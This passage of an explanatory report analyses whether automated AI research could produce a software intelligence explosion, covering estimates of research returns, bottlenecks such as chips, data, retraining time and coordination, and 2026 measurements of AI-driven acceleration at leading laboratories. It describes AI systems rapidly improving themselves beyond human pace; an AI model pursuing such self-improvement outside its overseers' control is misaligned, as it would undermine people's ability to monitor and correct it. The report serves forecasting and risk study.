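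The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, combines the two effects and is the easiest part of the model to estimate. If A and E both grow at steady rates, E^λ/A^β must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore r is the growth rate of the output, A, divided by the growth rate of the input, E.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who documented the falling productivity of semiconductor research, also studied the American economy as a whole. Their figure for r was about 0.32, with λ set at 1 and β at about 3.1. At that β, once productivity has doubled, the country needs more than eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho re-examined the data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). From 1948 to 2014 productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which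 gives an r of about 0.27.

This evidence is weaker than the precise figures suggest. Productivity and research effort rose together so steadily that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that λ was zero and research effort as measured had no effect. Someone with other reasons to believe that research effort matters can still trust their estimate of the ratio, about 0.25, but the data alone do not establish that ideas get harder to find.

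### Replacing the researchers with software

With r at 0.3, the American economy kept growing because the number of researchers kept rising. If it had stopped rising, growth would have slowed. Full automation of AI research would change where the researchers come from. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run twice as many AI researchers once its software became twice as efficient, so E would equal kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

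dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law again, with a growth exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, r and p are both above 1, so growth accelerates and A reaches infinity in the equation at a definite date. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If AI software had the same r as the American economy, growth would slow down even with every researcher automated.

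How fast growth accelerates depends on β as well as r, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). When r is 2, p is 2 if β is 1, but only 1.1 if β is 0.1.

Progress can still speed up dramatically for a time when r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands. Suppose that automation multiplies research labour by a hundred overnight, that λ is 0.75 and β is 1, and that software quality had been doubling every 4.5 months. Progress becomes about 32 times as fast. The next doubling takes a little over four days, and each later one takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. Ten doublings take about three and a half months, instead of nearly four years at the old pace. Fitting years of advances into months is an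 intelligence explosion by the usual definition, even though r is only 0.75 and progress slows steadily after the initial jump. The example assumes that research needs only labour.

### Estimates of r for software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models. They measured output using published estimates of how quickly the computing needed to train a system to a given level of performance had fallen. They measured input by counting the papers published in each field, assuming that more papers meant more research effort. They then started with a wide range of possible values for λ and β and gave more weight to those that fitted the data.

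Others have used different fields and measures. Erdil and colleagues studied the progress from 2013 to 2024 of Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually. They converted its rating gains into equivalent savings in computing, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden based the simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) on computer vision. The simulations hold computing constant and let research labour grow in proportion to software quality. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) divided the pace of improvement in several areas of software by the growth of research inputs, and gave a range without a central figure.

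The newest estimate, by Tadepalli in October 2026, divides the growth in AI efficiency (about 1.33 doublings a year) by the growth in staff at the leading laboratories (about 1.24 doublings a year). The result is 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to sustain the pace.

| Source | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
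| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | – | 1–4 |

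Every central estimate is far above the figure for the American economy, and all but one are above 1, which makes sustained acceleration a serious possibility. But Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend well below 1, and their interval for language models only just excludes 1. The seven estimates are also not fully independent, because two of them concern computer vision and Tadepalli took one of the figures for staff growth from Ho and Whitfill.

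The only central estimate below 1 is for Stockfish, which also has the best record of output, a long series of measured ratings. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each of their fields and had to assume that progress was steady. But Stockfish is one program for one game, and good ideas may run out sooner there than in a young field with many open directions.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of input for language models, based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers since late 2022. Computing grew by about 1.9 doublings a year and staff by about 1.2. Weighting computing at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives about 1.7 doublings of input a year. Software efficiency rose by about 1.6 doublings a year, so r is about 0.95. Measuring input this way moves language models from the highest estimate in the table to just below the threshold.

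### Tenfold speed in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate that progress would take 17 months to become ten times as fast. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes p equal to 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. A has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to increase tenfold. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training.

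| Doublings completed | Months since the start | Length of latest doubling (months) | Speed of progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 16.1 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 11.4 |

At ten times the original speed, what used to take a year takes about five weeks.

If the series continues, it sums to 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months, at which point A is infinite. The growth rate on this hyperbola is inversely proportional to the time left, so it reaches ten times its starting value when a tenth of the 19 months remains. It reaches a hundred times that value six days before the end, when each doubling takes less than a day and a half. Real research may stop following the equation much earlier, because training a leading model can take three months or more and the third doubling already takes less than that.

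The dates depend on details that nobody knows well. Li and colleagues note that the 4.5 months could also describe the growth rate at the start, instead of the length of the first doubling. The first doubling then takes 3.9 months and infinity comes after 16.65 months, before Chan and colleagues' version reaches tenfold speed. All the times are also proportional to the length of the first doubling, so an older estimate for language models, that the computing needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, would delay tenfold speed to about 32 months.

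A larger problem is that a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than two and a half times as fast, which is hard to believe if extra researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either alone. But the 17-month figure depends on the difference between them. If r stays the same and λ is 0.75, β is 0.54 and the difference shrinks from 0.39 to 0.21. Progress then takes about 30 months to become ten times as fast, and the software has to improve about 60,000-fold (16 doublings) instead of a few hundredfold.

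The result is even more sensitive to r. With Tadepalli's 1.07 and the same β of 1.01, reaching tenfold speed takes seven years and 47 doublings of software efficiency, an improvement of more than a hundred trillion times. Progress would probably hit some ceiling first. An r slightly above 1 therefore meets the mathematical condition for a blow-up but does not make a rapid intelligence explosion likely.

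Chan and colleagues' version requires r to stay near 1.4 for eight or nine doublings. That is not obviously too many, since researchers doubled the efficiency of language models nearly thirteen times between 2012 and 2023. But the computing available to them also grew enormously over that period.

### How growing computers may inflate the estimates

Some algorithms save much more computing on large training runs than on small ones. Suppose that a new design halves the computing needed for a small model but cuts it to a tenth for a large one. If a company adopts the design and then buys more chips to move from small models to large ones, its measured efficiency rises tenfold, but most of that gain depends on the extra chips. In a software-driven explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so that part of the gain would not recur.

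Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Tadepalli draws on. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations and extended the comparisons to the largest training runs. Of the 6,930-fold gain in efficiency they could account for between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, including the transformer, the design behind current language models. The remaining gain was only about 2.6-fold over the eleven years.

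Dividing that slower growth by the recent growth in laboratory staff gives an r of only about 0.1. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the leading companies already have very large computers and would immediately get the full benefit of an innovation that works best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would lose only the extra benefit that old innovations gain as computers grow. The true figure for a software-driven explosion should therefore lie between 0.1 and the usual estimates, but the study does not show where.

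### What the estimates leave out

Most estimates of r count only improvements in the main training run, when a model learns from a very large body of text. They leave out gains from better scaffolds and from later training, which teaches a model to reason or follow instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved only its scaffold, so a measure of training efficiency would include none of its gains. If the omitted gains grew faster than the ones researchers counted, the true r is higher than estimated.

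The choice of how to measure research effort can also raise r. Ideas move between fields and from universities to companies. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. Laboratory staff have more than doubled each year since late 2022, but one estimate that Tadepalli mentions has research and engineering staff across the whole sector growing by only about 23 per cent a year. Using that figure to measure research effort would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Ho and Whitfill agree that a broader count would raise their estimates, but note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful because they may not work at the largest scale.

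The model may also understate the importance of talent. It treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could, a gain in the ability of AI researchers may be worth more than the same percentage gain in their number, and progress could accelerate even if r is below 1.

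### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

The condition r > 1 follows from E = kA if A measures inference efficiency, meaning how little computing a trained model needs to do its work. But most estimates of r use training efficiency. More efficient training lets a company build a better model with the same chips, but does not in itself let the company run more copies of the model.

Applying these estimates anyway requires assuming that doubling training efficiency makes a model worth twice as many researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable. If the effective number of researchers instead grows only as the square root of training efficiency, the growth exponent becomes 1 + λ/2 − β, and acceleration requires an r above 2, higher than any central estimate in the table. If the effective number grows as the square of training efficiency, an r above ½ is enough,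 and every central estimate qualifies. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and this uncertainty matters as much as the width of the published intervals.

The efficiency of running models and the efficiency of training them have at least improved at similar rates. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, but this includes the effects of cheaper chips and changes in pricing. Companies can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, without any new ideas. For a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running open models by a factor of 3.2 a year, compared with about 2.7 for training language models. This similarity gives some support for using one rate in place of the other, but the 3.2 estimate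 comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

Tadepalli gave the figure for running costs half the weight in the estimate of 1.07 and divided the other half equally among three measures of training efficiency, including the very low one that excludes scale-dependent gains. The running-cost figure alone would put r at about 1.36. In simulations that also required AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, efficiency growth accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a software-driven intelligence explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

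## What could hold the loop back: chips, data, time and human tasks

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 days thinking and programming, then wait 10 days for a model to train. If AI does the thinking and programming instantly, the project takes 10 days, which is ten times faster. More or smarter AI researchers cannot make it faster while the training run still takes 10 days.

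Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025) applied it to scientific progress in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times as fast. When f is 0.9, a tenfold speedup of that part makes the whole 5.3 times as fast, and a hundredfold speedup makes it 9.2 times as fast.

A tenfold speed-up would still count as an intelligence explosion, so a bottleneck can rule out a runaway without ruling out an explosion. The limit would also rise from tenfold to a hundredfold if better software cut the training run from ten days to one. How much a bottleneck matters therefore depends on how much of the work it affects now and whether better AI makes that part smaller. The condition that r must be above 1 accounts for neither, because it assumes research needs only labour.

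### Chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of artificial researchers grows while the stock of chips stays fixed, they might make up for the shortage by designing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. Labour and computing would then be substitutes. But if every promising idea needs a large test, untested ideas will accumulate for lack of chips, and labour and computing are complements.

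Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and computing doesn't, assuming both have equal weight in the standard formula.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 |

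When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. When σ is above 1, the condition is the usual one, that r is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the condition also depends on labour's weight in research. If that weight is one third, r has to be above 3, which is higher than any published central estimate.

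Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and estimates of the computing each company used for training. The more easily a company can replace staff with computing, the more it will shift towards computing when computing gets cheaper relative to staff. If a 1 per cent change in the relative price shifts the ratio of computing to staff by more than 1 per cent, σ is above 1.

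Their first version measures computing in raw operations and estimates σ at 2.58, which would make labour and computing strong substitutes. The second measures computing by how many experiments near the size of the latest models a company can afford. Its estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves almost nothing.

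The two versions apply different prices to the same history. One uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages. The companies bought far more computing per employee, as they would if it could replace staff. The other uses the price of an experiment close in size to the leading models, which rose faster than wages because those models grew so quickly. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if nothing else could replace those experiments. Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the leading models.

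Some statistical evidence supports the second version. If raw computing were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the first equation should not have changed the estimate, but it removed the substitution entirely. However, the second version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

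*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. That puts the ratio of experiments to training at nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define experiments differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

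The first estimate also depends heavily on the data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. The second figure is below the threshold, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The most promising way round a shortage of chips is to learn from smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are as good as full-sized ones, a company with a fixed supply of chips can run a thousand times as many, but the number then stops rising. AI researchers would therefore have to keep getting better at extrapolating, and some innovations, including the transformer, show most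 of their benefit only at large scale. More efficient software does not solve the problem by itself, because it improves the experiments and the full-sized models they have to match by the same proportion.

### Data

Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People can also write demonstrations for a model to copy, but they may struggle to do so for tasks the model already does better than they do.

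In mathematics and programming, a model can instead learn from its own attempts that pass an automatic check, as in STaR. More computing power produces more of this data. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an argument by Anson Ho and others that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of text matters less.

Much of AI research can use automatic checks too, as Karpathy's autoresearch does, but some parts of the work take far more resources to check than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take more resources to test. This could produce a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose that two necessary processes each use half of a company's computing, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. Overall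 efficiency doubles, and then further progress depends on the other process. Some of the easy gains are also limited. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

Outside AI research, laboratory work, manufacturing and patient trials often slow progress. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, instant design cuts the total from ten years to eight. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones explains how much AI can speed up a field in terms of the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A very intelligent system may therefore make little difference in a field where the remaining tasks are slow.

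The self-improvement loop does not need data from those fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities, and the economy, lag behind. In that case, a shortage of data would limit what an explosion could reach more than it would stop one. This assumes that the results of designing better learning methods can be checked, and new model designs take the most resources to check.

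### Time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether this delay would stop progress from accelerating. He started from a rough estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles.

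If a company has to retrain its models, it must also halve its training time to move twice as fast. It can use one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The speed of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five. Acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer but still happens, as long as the company can spread the training over its chips well enough to finish sooner.

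The extra doubling matters more when acceleration is fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the speed of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months to tenfold speed implies about 2.6 doublings, and adding one more lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

Davidson also built a simple model of a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research when software efficiency is already doubling about once a month and training still takes 100 days. Half of the computing goes to research and half to continual retraining. In one typical case, software efficiency reaches infinity after 16 months, or after 5 months if every improvement takes effect at once. If the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100, efficiency reaches infinity after 10 months. Davidson, who published the work as a rough note, concluded that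 an explosion would probably not run its course in under ten months unless training runs had become much shorter beforehand. The infinities arise because neither calculation sets a minimum length for a round.

Companies can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further or giving it a better scaffold, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much this can improve the model.

Another delay arises because some research steps have to follow others, however many researchers there are. The equation for research progress assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If λ is 0.75, a million times as many researchers make progress about 32,000 times as fast, and a year's worth takes 17 minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell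 finds this implausible. In his example, today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the project, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has the same problem. First, some of the calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but do not shorten any of them. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce. Nor can they test every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion weights were a single bit, storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

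He calls whatever raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once "parallelization technology". A good simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could test many changes on it simultaneously, and so does software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment this technology sets a ceiling on useful research effort, but research can raise the ceiling. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

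- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it makes no difference to an explosion.
- If it rises more slowly than their number but fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new ideas, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

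The earlier equation gives a rough threshold. Even when r is 1.4, well above 1, growth accelerates only if the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises by more than 64 per cent with each doubling of software efficiency.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and results immediately. Trammell expects a large but one-time gain from this. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may learn to make their agents more varied, however, and the ceiling matters less if each AI researcher becomes more intelligent, rather than the population just growing. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. He mainly objects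 to predicting when it will happen from past growth rates alone.

### Human tasks

In the opening example, the slow tenth of the work stays as slow as before. But when the slow part is human work, people whose tasks AI has taken over can move to the tasks that remain. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, each remaining task can have ten times as many people. Plentiful AI work can also make up for some of the work that people leave undone.

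Tadepalli's model of AI research includes both effects. The table shows how far unlimited AI labour can raise research output above the level people reach alone. The middle column assumes that plentiful work on one task cannot make up for a lack of work on another, so Amdahl's law applies again. The last column uses Tadepalli's own assumption that tasks can partly substitute for each other, with a σ of 0.61.

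| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit with no substitution | Limit with partial substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

In this model people always do some of the tasks, but progress can accelerate without end if the share they do shrinks quickly enough and AI becomes efficient enough to supply the labour for the rest. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing over more of them. Efficiency gains alone are not enough either, because the tasks left to people would then limit progress.

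Tadepalli estimated how quickly AI is taking over tasks by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the human-task limit by about 3.45 doublings, well above the one needed, though the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent. The calculation uses a task's length to measure how hard it is to automate. But deciding which project to pursue may take an experienced researcher an hour and remain hard to automate for years, which would make the true limit rise more slowly. The 49 per cent figure also doesn't account for any shortage of computing for experiments or training.

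AI could also relieve bottlenecks in one kind of research by speeding up another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, such as software and hardware, where progress in one speeds up progress in the others. Better chips run more AI researchers, which design better chips and software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

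In a simplified version with only software, S, and hardware, H, software might improve at a rate proportional to S^0.8 × H^0.3, and hardware at a rate proportional to H^0.8 × S^0.3. If either is held fixed, the other has a growth exponent of 0.8, so its percentage growth slows down. If the two rise together, each grows in proportion to its own level to the power 1.1, and both reach infinity in finite time. With 0.1 in place of 0.3, the combined exponent is only 0.9, and percentage growth slows even when both rise. Two feedback loops that would each slow down alone can therefore sustain each other's growth, but only if the links between them are strong enough.

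In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They also found that tasks that resist automation do not change this conclusion if AI takes over the others fast enough. This result shows what could happen in principle, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the rest.

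The hardware route also takes time. Forethought put the chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements, and chip production, which has the highest estimate, has to wait for new factories. A chip shortage could therefore end a software-driven explosion, but a slower acceleration could still follow over several years.

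### Slower, capped or prevented

The time needed to retrain models mainly slows an explosion, because the efficiency gains that drive progress can also shorten training. Tasks that still need humans cap the speed of research if their share stops shrinking. Coordination also caps it if the number of agents that can usefully work together stops rising. Under either cap, progress jumps to a higher speed and then slows as ideas get harder to find. A shortage of chips is the bottleneck most likely to prevent an explosion. If researchers can barely substitute for chips (σ close to zero), even the first hundredfold increase in researchers hardly speeds up progress.

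An experiment could separate these cases by varying the number of researchers and the amount of computing independently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of staff and computing. This would be expensive with human staff, but AI agents could replace them. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

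Combining the two designs would show where extra agents stop helping. If ten times as many agents add almost no progress without more computing, chips would prevent an explosion. If progress rises at first and then levels off, the test could be repeated with later generations of agents and better coordination software. A plateau that didn't move would be a cap, but it could mean only a delay if it kept rising fast enough. The experimenters would also need target models of several sizes, because tests on a small model alone cannot show whether useful experiments must grow with the leading models.

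Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper survey, which would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or twice as much of both. If labour and computing are close complements, doubling either alone should add little progress, while doubling both should add a lot. Managers have some experience of teams doubling in size, but automation could multiply research labour a hundredfold, and their answers about increases that large would be guesses.

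## What measurements inside AI laboratories show

Until somebody runs experiments like these, the best evidence is the figures that AI companies released in 2026 or let outsiders examine. Such figures can reflect three patterns: AI does more of the work but progress continues at the same speed, progress speeds up once and then stays at the faster pace, or progress keeps accelerating.

Suppose a company's software efficiency doubles once a year. If AI takes over most of the programming but the supply of chips limits the rate of progress, efficiency still doubles once a year. If the doubling time drops to six months and stays there, growth is faster but still exponential. Growth is super-exponential only if the doubling time keeps falling, to six months, then four, then three. On a logarithmic graph, a constant doubling time produces a straight line, a single drop in doubling time bends the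 line once, and super-exponential growth produces a curve that keeps getting steeper.

### The share of work that AI does

Most of the published figures concern automation. Chan and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

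The second figure is more informative because research involves much more than code. If that 26 per cent of the work had become instant and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely.

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the standard formula gives code and all other inputs equal weight, with a σ of 1, eight times the code produces 2.8 times as much research when the other inputs stay the same. The 2.8 figure would be lower if AI writes longer or less useful code than people do.

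By mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for each human workday. Running time is a poor measure of output because an agent that repeats a failed approach all day counts as much as one that finds an important bug. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI also saw more experiments and more delegation of complex tasks, but noted that its computing resources had grown and that people still had to steer the work. GPT-6 failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

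Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

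In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. His claim and the October report could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same speed.

### Anthropic's faster progress

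The best evidence of a higher speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

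METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

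The result depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The finding is also restricted to well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about open-ended work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this restriction, which makes the result sound broader than it is.

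*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

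In August, Anthropic had said more cautiously that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared that public statement with METR's calculation from the private version of the same report. One leading indicator there implied a factor of 1.97, though no existing measure is precise enough to distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

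A single very good model can also be mistaken for a faster rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, followed by improvement at the old rate, could explain the pattern in Anthropic's public models alone. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, ruled out that explanation. But comparing two periods cannot show whether progress is still accelerating.

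### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Capability depends on both the computing used in training and the efficiency of the software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing still does. For total progress to double from two units a year to four, software must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Allowing for other causes and for uncertainty about the doubling, Cotra estimated that software was improving two to three times as fast.

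Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimated that after several months at the higher speed, each researcher would have to work about ten times as fast as without AI.

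The increase depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If labour had two-thirds of the weight, the increase would be about three to five times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra noted that ten was close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but such reports are weak evidence. In April, when staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the real figure was about 1.55. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

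If research labour cannot replace experiments at all, extra AI labour achieves almost nothing without more chips to run experiments. So if METR is right that AI doubled the pace, either labour can partly replace experiments or the computing available for experiments also grew. Lorica reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

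### Trends across the industry

AI progress sped up before AI could do much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow about 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning. This suggests that a new training method can nearly double the speed of progress without a self-improvement loop.

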